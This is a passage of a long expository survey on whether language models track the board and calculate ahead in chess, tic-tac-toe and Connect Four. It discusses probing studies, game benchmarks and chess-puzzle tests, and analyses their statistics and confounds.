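Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers much like ChessGPT, one with eight layers and one with sixteen, on 16 million Lichess games. The larger model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, each differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

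For each square $i$ and layer $l$, he fitted the probe

$$P_{i,l} = \text{softmax}(A_l \cdot W_{i,l})$$

where $A_l$ is the list of 512 numbers that the layer outputs and $W_{i,l}$ is a table of weights. The result is a probability for each of 13 possibilities: an empty square, or one of six types of piece belonging to either side. The best probe on the larger model identified 99.6% of squares correctly. The same method on an untrained network reached 74.7%, largely because so many squares are empty. Even 99.6% means about one wrong square in every four boards.

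A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Karvonen also tried to change the internal board. He chose a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's pattern for that piece on that square from the model's activations, without changing the game record. This raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Most of the illegal moves without the change were attempts to move the missing piece. This is good evidence that the model uses its internal board to choose moves.

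Karvonen also found one reason a model may play badly after strange moves. When each game began with 20 random moves, the larger model's score against the weakest Stockfish level fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. A second probe, which estimated the players' strength, classified 99.4% of these games as the work of weak players. Karvonen then added a pattern associated with strong players to the model's activations, and the score rose to 43.2%, recovering about half of the loss. So the model had partly been imitating weak players, which was also one of Carlini's explanations for his results with false game histories.

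Some of the weak moves in the unusual positions that Pleiss and colleagues tested may have the same cause, though they did ask for the best move. That cause can't explain the illegal moves, because weak players' games on Lichess contain only legal ones. This is a good reason to treat illegal moves as the more reliable evidence.

### The limits of an internal board

A model's internal representation of the board can be good enough for ordinary games and still fail in other positions. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small chess transformers and had them play opponents designed to provoke illegal moves. The strongest opponent chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

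The models with the most training data gave legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games, but opponents could still induce illegal moves from all of them. One had learned from 16 million Lichess games, as Karvonen's models had. The strongest opponent induced an illegal move from it in about 38% of games that started from openings in the model's training data, and in 86.4% of games that started after 30 random moves by each side. Against an opponent that moved at random, the rate rose from 10.7% to 49.5%. The researchers conclude that the model hasn't learned the abstract rules. Even models trained only on chess break the rules more often in unfamiliar positions, and in this case FEN and general-purpose tokenizers can't be the cause.

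Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that the board found by a probe has much to do with the model's moves. One of their opponents played to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible, but it was among the less effective at causing illegal moves. When the Lichess-trained model made an illegal move against it, the move was legal on the probe's board only 19.3% of the time. In the other cases, the probe had read enough of the position from the network to show that the move was illegal.

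This seems to contradict Karvonen, but the two experiments looked at different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, while Karvonen found it most clearly at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller model and layer 12 of 16 in the larger one. When he altered the smaller model's internal board at just one layer, up to 85.5% of its moves were legal on the altered board if that layer was in the middle of the network. At the last layer, only 42.5% were, barely more than the 41.0% without any change. By then, the model has probably already used the board to choose a move. The weak connection that Balogh and Jelasity found at the last layer may therefore be poor evidence about the middle layers.

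None of this shows that a general-purpose model keeps an internal board. The small models were trained only on chess, so tracking the pieces was one of the best ways to reduce their training error. A general-purpose model can reduce its error far more by getting better at ordinary text. The small models also read game records, while most chat models in the tests had to read a FEN, which is a different task. The strongest candidate is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which could hardly have played so many legal moves without tracking the pieces in some way, but outsiders couldn't check because they didn't have its weights.

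Behavioural evidence mostly suggests that chat models do not track the board. In ChessArena's Blindfold games, where the models saw only the moves, Liu and colleagues concluded that non-thinking models had virtually no ability to reconstruct the board. Reasoning models tried to reconstruct it in writing, but only o3 did so satisfactorily. However, the researchers judged the models by what they wrote, and a model can track a board without writing it down, as Karvonen's did.

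*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach general-purpose models chess, with a chess network scoring the moves. The models made no meaningful progress unless the prompt listed the legal moves.

A probe could help explain illegal moves by an open-weight model such as Qwen3-235B-A22B. If the probe recovered the correct board from the model's activations in positions where the model moved illegally, the model must have represented the position correctly but failed to apply the rules. If the recovered board was also wrong, the error probably began in the model's representation of the position.

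## Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four

Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four have short rules, which makes it easier to separate the causes of a bad move. In chess, several causes can act at once, such as an unfamiliar position, notation that is hard to read, or the need to look many moves ahead to find the right reply. In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns marking squares on a 3×3 grid, and three in a line wins. In Connect Four, they take turns dropping discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, each disc falls to the lowest free place, and four in a line wins. Neither game has anything like check or castling, and a move is legal if the square is empty or the column has room, so a model that breaks the rules has probably misread the board.

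Both games also have known solutions. With perfect play, tic-tac-toe is a draw and the first player wins Connect Four. A tester can therefore grade moves against the solution instead of an engine's estimate, and can state exactly how far ahead a player would need to calculate. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of possible positions as about $10^3$ for tic-tac-toe, $10^{13}$ for Connect Four and $10^{44}$ for chess.

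When both players choose tic-tac-toe moves at random, the first player wins about 58% of games, the second wins 29%, and 13% are draws. The draw rate can be calculated exactly, since 16 of the 126 ways to fill the grid with five Xs and four Os have no three in a row, or 12.7%. Because moving first is such an advantage, a model that wins 58% of its games as X against a random player has shown no skill.

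### One board, three tests

In this position, the digits number the empty squares and X is to move:

```
 X | O | 3
---+---+---
 4 | X | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | O
```

X opened in the top left corner, O replied on square 2, X took the centre, and O blocked the diagonal on square 9. The game provides a test at each of three depths, counting each player's turn as one move:

- **Completing a line takes one move.** Suppose X plays 4 and O plays 7. X can now win on 6, and only has to check its own possible moves to find this. O also has two in a line on the bottom row, so a model that blocks out of habit would play 8 and end up with a draw.
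- **Blocking a line takes two.** Just before O took square 9, X was threatening to complete the diagonal there. O had to consider its own move and X's reply.
- **Making a double threat takes three.** In the position shown, X can play 4, which threatens to win on both 6 and 7. O can block only one of them, so X wins on the next turn. Playing 7 works too, because it threatens 3 and 4.

Preventing a double threat can take more lookahead. O's first reply, on square 2, was the losing move, because only the centre draws against a corner opening. To calculate that square 2 loses, O would have to look six moves ahead: its own move, X's reply in the centre, the forced block on 9, X's double threat, another block and X's win.

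A player choosing at random would complete the line one time in three, find the block one time in six and make the double threat two times in five, so scores at different depths are comparable only after adjusting for chance. A model may also recognise the pattern without calculating, so the depths describe the task and not necessarily how the model solves it.

### Four OpenAI models against a random player

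*Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay* (Carvalho, Knap and Pollice, 2024) tested four OpenAI chat models on both games. The prompt explained the rules, showed the board in text characters, and told the model it would lose if it answered with anything but coordinates, so the models moved without writing out any reasoning first. The model always went first, against an opponent that moved at random. In tic-tac-toe, an illegal move lost the game.

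These are the tic-tac-toe results at two temperatures, with the random baseline for comparison:

| First player | Won, temp. 0 | Lost, temp. 0 | Won, temp. 0.5 | Lost, temp. 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 47% | 24% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 25% | 77% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39% | 92% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 89% | 59% | 25% |
| Random player | 58% | 29% | 58% | 29% |

A perfect program won 996 of 1,000 games against the same kind of opponent and drew the other four. GPT-4o came fairly close at its best setting, but GPT-3.5 never beat the random baseline, partly because it made illegal moves. According to Carvalho and colleagues, it kept playing in the middle row even when the square was taken, which lost the game automatically.

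Carvalho and colleagues summarize each model by its best result across four temperatures, which makes all of them look better. GPT-4o is listed with a 92% win rate, but it won only 50% of its games at temperature 0, where it played deterministically. A deterministic model repeats a mistake every time the same board comes up, which happens often because there are so few possible openings. That may be why GPT-4o-mini lost 89% of its games at temperature 0. A model that played badly but legally would be unlikely to lose that often to a random opponent, so illegal moves probably account for many of the losses, even though Carvalho and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini made far fewer of them than GPT-3.5.

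The Connect Four results look better and more even across models. At their best temperatures, the four models won between 76% and 80% of their games. But they strongly preferred the middle column, even when it was full. A player can get the same result by playing only that column.

Suppose a program drops every disc into the middle column. It wins with its fourth disc if the random opponent misses that column three times in a row, which has a probability of $(6/7)^3$, or 63%. The board in this test had seven rows instead of the usual six, so if the opponent blocks after the program's first or second disc, there is still room for four more discs on top. Adding these two cases gives

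$$\left(\frac{6}{7}\right)^3\left(1 + \frac{1}{7} + \frac{6}{49}\right) \approx 79.7\%$$

GPT-4 won 80% of its games at both temperature 0 and 0.5, GPT-4o won 79% and 80%, and GPT-4o-mini won 75% and 79%. The match doesn't prove that the models played exactly this way, but it does mean that their win rates are no evidence that they took the opponent's discs into account. A random opponent is too weak to test whether a model can block.

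### Seven models against each other

In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions*, Topsakal, Edell and Harper (2024) had seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta play one another and a random player. The 2,310 games covered tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game on a larger board. Models had to give each move as a row and column in a fixed format, without commentary, so these moves were also made without reasoning first. Any other answer counted as invalid.

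After an invalid move, the program sent the model an explanation of the error and prompted it again. It disqualified a player who made more than three invalid moves in tic-tac-toe or more than six in Connect Four. The random player chose from all the squares, including occupied ones, so it was often disqualified. A win against it therefore means less than a win against the random player that Carvalho and colleagues used.

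The games between the models are more informative. When the prompt listed the occupied squares as coordinates, the models played 210 games of tic-tac-toe against each other, and only one ended in a disqualification. Perfect players would have drawn all 210. The models drew 21, or 10%, slightly below the 13% that two random players would draw. They followed the rules well but often failed to stop the other side from completing a line. (There were fewer than 210 independent games in effect, since each pairing played five times from each side and often got the same result every time.)

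Topsakal and colleagues also counted missed wins and missed blocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest entrants, missed 9 wins and 20 blocks per 100 valid moves in tic-tac-toe with the list of coordinates. These rates understate how often it missed an available win or block, because the total includes moves where neither was possible. For example, no player can complete a line before their third move. A player makes three or four moves in a typical game, so 20 missed blocks per 100 moves is roughly two in every three games.

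The models generally missed more blocks than wins in both tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. In Connect Four with the list, Claude 3 Sonnet missed 1.28 blocks and 0.88 wins per game, and Gemini 1.5 Flash missed 0.95 and 0.22. This is consistent with a task getting harder with each extra move of depth, but the counts can't establish it, because the two kinds of opportunity may not come up equally often and a player can miss the same win several times in a row. A better measure would divide the misses by the number of positions in which a win or a block was available.

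### Tests that allow written reasoning

There seem to be no published results for 2026 models playing tic-tac-toe or Connect Four with reasoning switched off. The more recent tests let the model reason first, so they don't measure how well it plays without reasoning.

Yao and colleagues used prompts that asked for a chain of thought, gave the model a list of legal moves, and allowed up to ten retries after an illegal one. In tic-tac-toe against a perfect program, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 drew 70% of its games, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew 60%, DeepSeek-R1 drew 10%, and GPT-4o drew none. The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests that each model played about ten games. These results also differ from the ratings based on games between models, in which GPT-4o (1,025) was well above GPT-4 Turbo (857). Human players were rated 1,415, higher than any model.

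In Connect Four, every model lost every game to a perfect program. Some of these losses may have been unavoidable, because a perfect program that moves first always wins. The models' moves were among the program's top three choices between 70% and 87% of the time, but random moves would be among them at least 43% of the time, because there are at most seven columns to choose from. A separate analysis found that the models rarely made illegal moves in the simpler games and made them more often in chess.

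*TTT-Bench* (2025) comes closest to the three tests above. It gave open reasoning models positions that called for a win, a block or a fork, which is another name for a double threat. The table gives the accuracy of four of them on ordinary tic-tac-toe:

| Model | Win | Block | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 98.1% | 95.8% | 82.4% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.8% | 94.3% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.5% | 67.5% | 52.0% |
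| Sky-T1-32B-Preview | 76.9% | 46.3% | 51.4% |

All 11 models did better on wins than on blocks, and nine did better on blocks than on forks. Chance may have helped the other two if the fork positions had more than one correct answer, as the board above does. Even with written reasoning, accuracy mostly fell as the models had to look further ahead. On three less familiar games of the same type, QwQ-32B's accuracy on forks fell to between 37% and 51%.

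Newer models play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly when they reason. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) set reasoning effort to high and had each model play 100 games against a perfect program. Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all of them, GPT-5.4 drew 96, and GLM-5.2, an open model, drew 91. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, drew 76. GPT-5 nano had more room for improvement at medium effort, so they used that setting for later experiments. This is weak evidence that its tic-tac-toe play depends on reasoning, but they didn't switch reasoning off altogether.

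In Connect Four, the three leading models each played ten games against a program that uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which evaluates moves by playing out many random continuations. The program ran 5,000 continuations per move, enough for strong but imperfect play. The models lost all 30 games, although they moved first in half of them and could have won those with perfect play. GLM-5.2 lasted an average of only 6.2 moves, so its opponent often needed just a few more than the minimum of four discs. All three models had won every game against a random player, which again shows that such wins are weak evidence of skill.

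Models may struggle with unusual positions here, as they do in chess. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, failed to give a usable move in 8 of its 100 tic-tac-toe games against the perfect program but in 23 of 100 against the weaker one. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker program's mistakes led to positions that are rare in training data.

### Why a simple game might go worse than chess

Language models seem better at chess than at tic-tac-toe partly because the comparison mixes different models. The completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess well, but none of these studies tested it at tic-tac-toe or Connect Four. The "GPT-3.5" that often lost to a random player was the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo, which is also bad at chess. GPT-4o won up to 92% of its tic-tac-toe games against a random player but mostly drew with one at chess. No one has shown that the same model, answering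 immediately, is better at chess than at tic-tac-toe.

Surprisingly, a model that can discuss strategy fails to block two in a row. When Carvalho and colleagues asked GPT-4o how to play tic-tac-toe well, it recommended taking the centre, blocking the opponent's pairs and building forks. Such advice might not carry over into play for four reasons, some of which researchers have tested much more than others.

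Recorded chess games are plentiful, but hardly anyone writes down a game of tic-tac-toe. A model may have read a lot of advice about tic-tac-toe but very few examples of its actual task, choosing the next move in a particular game. This is a guess, because developers don't publish their training data, and Rada and Lisý assume instead that examples of good and bad play are probably common. Testing this guess would require training a model on many recorded games of tic-tac-toe and comparing it with an otherwise identical model that had seen none.

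Rada and Lisý tested whether reasoning models rely on memories of tic-tac-toe by disguising it as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The two games are equivalent because the numbers can be arranged in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. In a harder version, they added 5 to every number and raised the target to 30. GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves fell from 88.0% to 78.5%, and GPT-OSS 120B's from 90.1% to 77.9%. Three of the other four models did better than on the ordinary game, and one did equally well. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mentioned tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries but chose an optimal move 99.1% of the time. These models evidently don't need to recognise the game to play it well. However, they could work out the disguise in writing, which a model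 that answers immediately can't do.

Drawing the board as characters is the only one of the four explanations that anyone seems to have tested on immediate moves. Topsakal and colleagues ran the same games with the occupied squares listed as coordinates and with the board drawn in letters, using "e" for an empty square. With the drawn board, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's missed wins in tic-tac-toe rose from 9 to 21 per 100 moves, and its missed blocks from 20 to 28. Disqualifications in games between models rose from 1 to 12 out of 210, and 10 of those 12 games involved Gemini 1.5 Flash.

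The effect on GPT-4 Turbo in Connect Four was much larger. It was disqualified in about 76% of its 70 games with the drawn board, while at most 5 of its 70 games with the list ended in a disqualification of either player. Only the board format and its description changed between the prompts, so the drawing must have caused most of these failures. But the format doesn't explain all of the models' mistakes, because they also missed many blocks with the list.

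A list of coordinates avoids drawing the board, but the model must work out which squares form a line. To see that an opponent on 1,1 and 2,2 must be blocked on 3,3, it has to compare the numbers or remember the pattern. Carvalho and colleagues numbered rows and columns from 0, Topsakal and colleagues numbered them from 1, and neither group tried both. A simple experiment would be to present the same positions with squares numbered 1 to 9, as in the board above, or with names such as "top left".

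A tokenizer may merge several squares of a drawn row such as "eXe" into one token, or split two similar rows differently. Carvalho and colleagues mention single-character tokens and text-drawn boards as possible weaknesses of their test, but they didn't vary either. Adding spaces between the letters would barely change the drawing but would make each square more likely to get its own token. If the spaces had eliminated most of GPT-4 Turbo's disqualifications, tokenisation would have been the likely cause. If the disqualifications had remained, a more likely cause would have been difficulty relating one row of the drawing to the next.

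## Chess puzzles as a test of calculation

Chess puzzles show almost as clearly as tic-tac-toe how far ahead a player must look. A puzzle is a position, usually from a real game, in which one move is much better than the rest because it forces mate or wins material whatever the opponent does. The answer is either right or wrong, and the forced line has a known length. The move that looks best at first often fails because of a reply that the solver has to foresee. Whole games test calculation less precisely, since most positions allow several reasonable moves and a weak opponent may never punish a bad one.

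### A mate in two

One of the two sample puzzles in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* has a Lichess puzzle rating of only 695, which makes it easy for people. Capitals are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and Black is to move:

```
8  . . . . r . k .
7  p . . . . p p p
6  . p q . . . . .
5  . . . . . b . .
4  . . . Q . . . .
3  P . . . B . . .
2  . P . . . P P P
1  . . R . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
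```

White's rook on c1 is attacking the black queen. Black's tempting move, Rxe3, loses a rook for a bishop. It captures the bishop and threatens mate with Re1, which works if White takes the queen. But White can instead play Qxe3, which takes the rook, guards e1 and leaves the black queen under attack.

The solution is Qxc1+, which gives up the queen for a rook. If White's bishop recaptures, it leaves the e-file, and Black mates with Re1 because White's own pawns trap the king. If White blocks the check with Qd1, Black mates by taking that queen. A "mate in two" counts only the attacker's moves, so the solver has to consider three turns, as with the double threat in tic-tac-toe.

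A player could also find Qxc1+ without calculating. The move captures the most valuable piece available, gives check and removes the piece that was attacking the queen. The final mate is also one of the most familiar patterns in chess.

### First moves and whole lines

Simple rules do surprisingly well on puzzles. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) includes a rule that plays mate if it can, otherwise the best capture, and otherwise a check. Without considering any replies, it finds the first move in 38.0% of the test puzzles and in 26.8% of those that involve a sacrifice. A language model that scores 30% on first moves might therefore be doing nothing more sophisticated.

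Some tests count only the first move, while others require the whole solution. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), a study of language models trained on chess, reports both, as the share of positions in which the model finds the best move and the share of puzzles in which it finds every one. If a model finds each move with probability $p$, independently of the others, it solves a puzzle of $n$ moves with probability

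$$P_{\text{solved}} = p^n$$

A player with an 80% chance of finding each move, regardless of how much of the line is left, would solve 51% of three-move puzzles and 33% of five-move puzzles. Scores that require the whole line to be correct therefore fall with length even when the chance of finding each move stays the same.

The model doesn't need to see the whole line at the start, because after its first move it gets the opponent's reply and has a shorter line left to solve. A full solution is better evidence of calculation than a lucky first move, but the model could still have recognized each move separately.

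Some puzzles break the rule that only one move is correct. For seven puzzles in the visual diffusion study, Stockfish did not choose the official answer at any search depth up to 30. Six of these were mates in one where another move also gave mate. *Generalization or Memorization?* avoids this problem by also accepting moves that Stockfish rates as equally good.

### OpenAI's fine-tuned base models

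*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used chess puzzles to study supervision, and its results about chess are partly a by-product. Humans may one day have to train models more capable than themselves. As a small-scale analogy, OpenAI's researchers had weak models train stronger ones. They used base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute ranged over seven orders of magnitude.

The researchers gave the models the moves leading up to each Lichess puzzle position, repeating the move number before Black's move, as in GPT-4's chess data. For the puzzle above, the record ends with "22. Rc1 22..." and the correct continuation is "Qxc1+", so the models had to answer with a move immediately. The researchers scored only the first move, even when the solution was longer.

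A weak model learned from 50,000 puzzles with correct answers. It then answered another 50,000, and a stronger model trained on those answers, including the wrong ones. For comparison, the researchers also trained the stronger model on correct answers, and they tested everything on 5,000 further puzzles. The main measure was the share of the gap between the two models that weak supervision recovered:

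$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

When a stronger model learned from the answers of a weaker model close to it in size, it could close more than 40% of the gap between the weaker model's accuracy and the accuracy the stronger model reaches when trained on correct answers. With the smallest weaker models, it closed almost none of the gap. Using a chain of intermediate models, each of which trained the next, improved the results.

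The larger models solved more puzzles than the smaller ones, both with and without fine-tuning on correct answers. The paper plots these accuracies as curves without printing the percentages, so the direction of the trend is clearer than any exact figure.

Puzzle accuracy after fine-tuning is different from how well a model plays without it. A base model imitates players, who often miss tactics. Fine-tuning on 50,000 puzzles teaches the model that a decisive move is always available where the game record ends, and may also teach it new tactical patterns. Either could raise its score, but the higher score wouldn't mean that the model played that well in ordinary games.

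Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. Some models fine-tuned with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than they had without fine-tuning. A model's score, with or without fine-tuning, can therefore understate what it could do with the right training.

### Completion and chat models answering at once

The best-known completion model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, does well on puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues gave it 10,000 Lichess puzzles with the full game record, and it solved 66.5% of them. A puzzle counted as solved only if the entire solution matched. If every puzzle had been two moves long, that score would correspond to finding about 82% of the individual moves. The puzzles were rated from 399 to 2,867, so the model was not tested only on easy positions.

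Chat models did far worse on *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?*, a public test by the search company Kagi. It uses 1,000 puzzles randomly sampled from the Lichess database. Kagi gave the models each position in FEN notation and told them to output only the move, so the results roughly measure immediate play. One Gemini model did not follow the instructions under any prompt Kagi tried, so Kagi gave it no score.

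The last column below shows what share of the legal answers was correct:

| Model | Solved | Illegal | Solved, legal answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.1% | 12.7% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 16.3% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4 | 19.5% | 18.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2% | 46.4% | 13.4% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2.3% | 68.3% | 7.3% |
| Mistral Large | 0.4% | 81.3% | 2.1% |

A player who picked at random among 30 legal moves would be right about 3% of the time. Mistral Large's legal moves were correct no more often than that. GPT-4o's legal moves were correct far more often than the other models', so illegal moves explain only part of the gap between GPT-4o and the others.

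The test did not include a completion model, so the natural comparison is between gpt-3.5-turbo's 2.3% here and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's 66.5%. The completion model scored far higher even though it had to find whole lines. But the puzzles were different, and the completion model was given a game record while the chat model was given a FEN.

The sample prompt on Kagi's page also contradicts itself. The FEN gives the move to Black, but the question asks for White's best move. This may be only a slip in the documentation, but if the models received prompts like this, the tester's error caused some of their failures.

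There is more recent evidence from Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They gave models 559 test puzzles of one to five moves, with a FEN and a list of the legal moves, and required every move of the solution. They set reasoning to low or left it at the provider's default for most models, and reported the average number of output tokens:

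| Model | Output tokens per move | Puzzles solved | Illegal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 13 | 14.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 11.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15 | 8.5% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12 | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7% | 0.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 8,227 | 31.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 944 | 55.4% | 0.2% |

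The first five models wrote little more than the move in the required format. They answered in about three seconds or less on average, which leaves little time for hidden reasoning. Their scores can reasonably count as immediate play, although the researchers did not set out to measure it. The last three models reasoned first. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved twice as many puzzles as Flash Lite, but they are different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the difference.

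These results suggest that chat models from late 2025 and 2026 still have difficulty with short tactics when they answer immediately, even when given the legal moves. However, most of the models tested are cheap, and the strongest models of 2026 might do better. The scores also can't be compared directly with Kagi's, because Kagi asked for one move and Lesort and colleagues asked for whole solutions.

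Attempts to teach general-purpose models to solve puzzles have had limited success. Hwang, Lee and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, but accuracy levelled off at 25–30%, according to Lesort and colleagues. Instead of training the models, Lesort and colleagues tried six automatic methods of improving the prompt, which rewrote the instructions, added solved examples or did both. Performance improved for some combinations of model and method, stayed the same for others and got worse for the rest.

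### Epoch AI's new positions

A public puzzle is a poor test if the model saw the answer in training, and the score alone can't show whether it did. Lichess publishes its puzzles for anyone to download, and Kagi's set of 1,000 has been public since 2024. On Hacker News, freediver, who maintains Kagi's test, reported that GPT-4.5 solved 85% and called the result "unexpected and somewhat scary", provided the model had not trained on the puzzles.

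Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids the problem with 100 positions that appear in no other source. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, generated them in three steps:

1. A program played the first six moves of each game at random.
2. Stockfish, weakened to a random strength, played the rest.
3. Stockfish at full strength then looked for positions with a single best move that the weakened version had missed.

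The program discarded positions where the best move was to take an undefended piece, or to take a piece with a less valuable one. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by following a simple rule about captures.

Epoch AI prompts models to "work through the problem carefully" and allows up to a million output tokens, so the scores are not evidence of how well models choose moves without reasoning first. The best model scored below 40% when the benchmark was published in December 2025, and there are no separate scores with reasoning switched off. In the current version, if a model uses up its allowance, the program requests a move at the lowest reasoning effort, so even that answer isn't immediate.

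Epoch AI also tested five human players on 20 puzzles each:

| Player's rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| 2000 (online rating) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |
| 1700 | 47% (of 19) | 6.5 minutes |

With so few puzzles, a score of 75% is compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 91%. The table still shows that strong players miss many of these moves even with several minutes to think. The puzzles given to people were also slightly harder than the full set, since AI models scored 5.4 percentage points lower on them on average. To compare people with models that answer without reasoning first, the people would have to answer within a second or two.

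In October 2026, an auditing organisation called Generality Labs reviewed the benchmark and rated it "Verified". It found a negligible number of errors in how a language model extracted the answers for grading. Several versions of Claude often ran out of tokens before answering, which was a more serious problem. The auditors also objected that Epoch AI had not documented the changes between versions.

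Epoch AI released version 2 on 14 October. A program now compares each move directly with the answer key, and models that stop early get a prompt to continue. Epoch AI reran every model it could and stopped showing the old scores, which were similar but not exactly comparable. It could not establish which version of Stockfish had created the puzzles, so nobody can reproduce the answer key exactly.

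### Does accuracy fall with length?

If a model can look only a few moves ahead, its accuracy should drop when the solution is longer than that. The most direct data come from *Can Large Language Models Play Games?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on mates in three to eight moves. For each move, the researchers sampled 20 answers and played the most common legal one. The model had to deliver mate within the required number of moves.

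They also combined the model with Monte Carlo tree search, which explored only the moves the model suggested. The third column below, which is not from their paper, gives the success rate of an imaginary player who has a 55% chance of finding each move, however many moves remain.

| Moves to mate | Model alone | 55% chance per move | Model with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 17% | 74% |
| 4 | 15% | 9% | 67% |
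| 5 | 5% | 5% | 19% |
| 6 | 4% | 3% | 24% |
| 7 | 1% | 2% | 37% |
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 43% |

The model's success falls from 10–15% to zero, but the imaginary player does about the same. With only 100 puzzles at each length, the differences between the two columns are too small to rule out a constant chance of success per move. The model may be limited in how far ahead it can see, but these results don't show that it is.

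The last column is more informative. Guo and colleagues raised the model's success rate on three-move mates from 10% to 74% by adding search. The model must often have suggested the right move, even when it suggested another move more often. It evidently could not reliably tell which of its suggestions worked, and the search tested them by playing them out. The gain also depended on the model's suggestions, since search without them solved only 33%, even with 200 times as many simulations.

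The combined system also did better on mates in eight than on mates in five, so a longer mate is not always harder. Guo and colleagues chose the 100 highest-rated puzzles at each length, so all of them are unusually hard, though not necessarily equally hard. This selection also explains why the model did so much worse here than on the broader set that Ruoss and colleagues used.

Puzzle ratings also tend to rise with the length of the solution, because they reflect how often people solve a puzzle and people find long lines difficult. In the set that Lesort and colleagues assembled, all puzzles of one or two moves are rated below 2,000 and all longer ones above. Higher-rated puzzles in that set were solved less often, but no analysis of it can separate the effect of rating from that of length.

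Accuracy also falls steeply on harder puzzles for models that reason before answering. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 used an average of about 12,200 tokens per puzzle and solved 95% of beginner puzzles but 31% of expert ones. GPT-5's chat version averaged 925 tokens and solved 52% and 18%. For both, the expert solve rate was about a third of the beginner rate. A fine-tuned model from Liu and colleagues, which writes an analysis before it moves, solved 31.5% of the lowest-rated puzzles and none of the highest-rated ones when given a list of legal moves.

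If a model's accuracy doesn't fall as puzzle solutions get longer, that is weak evidence that it calculates long lines. A famous five-move mate may be easy to recognise from the first position, and a model that has memorised a leaked answer doesn't need to calculate the line. When only the first move is scored, a model can also get credit for a long puzzle by playing an obvious check.

The visual diffusion study labels each puzzle with the shallowest search depth at which Stockfish chooses the answer. This is a better way to group puzzles than by length, but it is still imperfect, because a depth-1 search also follows captures until the position is quiet and evaluates the result with a network trained on deeper searches. The simple rule about mates, captures and checks finds only 42.3% of the answers to depth-1 puzzles.

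A more convincing test would score first moves on newly generated puzzles, group the puzzles by search depth within a narrow band of ratings, and leave out those that a simple rule can solve. If accuracy stayed steady up to a certain depth and then fell sharply, the most likely explanation would be a limit on calculation. The model would also need the full game record, because with only a FEN it could fail to reconstruct the position before calculating any moves.

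## Whether immediate moves involve lookahead

A chess player can find a mate in two by calculating it, recognizing the pattern or remembering the game, and the moves look the same in each case. It is similarly hard to tell from a language model's immediate moves whether it looked ahead. Asking the model helps little, because any explanation it gives comes after the move.

### Three accounts of a good move

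A model could arrive at a good immediate move in three ways:

- Recall: the training text contained the position, and the model continues as the recorded game did.
- Recognition: the model has learned which moves tend to be good in positions with certain features, such as a king trapped behind its own pawns. It applies this knowledge without working out what happens next.
- Lookahead: the model's layers represent moves that could follow, and these affect which move it plays now.

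These can work together, as they do in people. A strong player recognises a few promising moves and calculates only those. Each account taken alone makes different predictions:

| Test | Recall | Recognition | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel position | Poor moves once the game leaves the records | Good moves while the position resembles familiar ones | Good moves wherever the model has the board right |
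| Quiet sacrifice | Finds only known examples | Misses most of them | Finds those that pay off soon enough |
| Longer forced line | Length makes no difference | Gradual decline, as long patterns are rarer | Steady results up to some depth, then a sharp fall |
| Altered board | Same move as before | Same move, unless the changed detail is part of the pattern | A different move |

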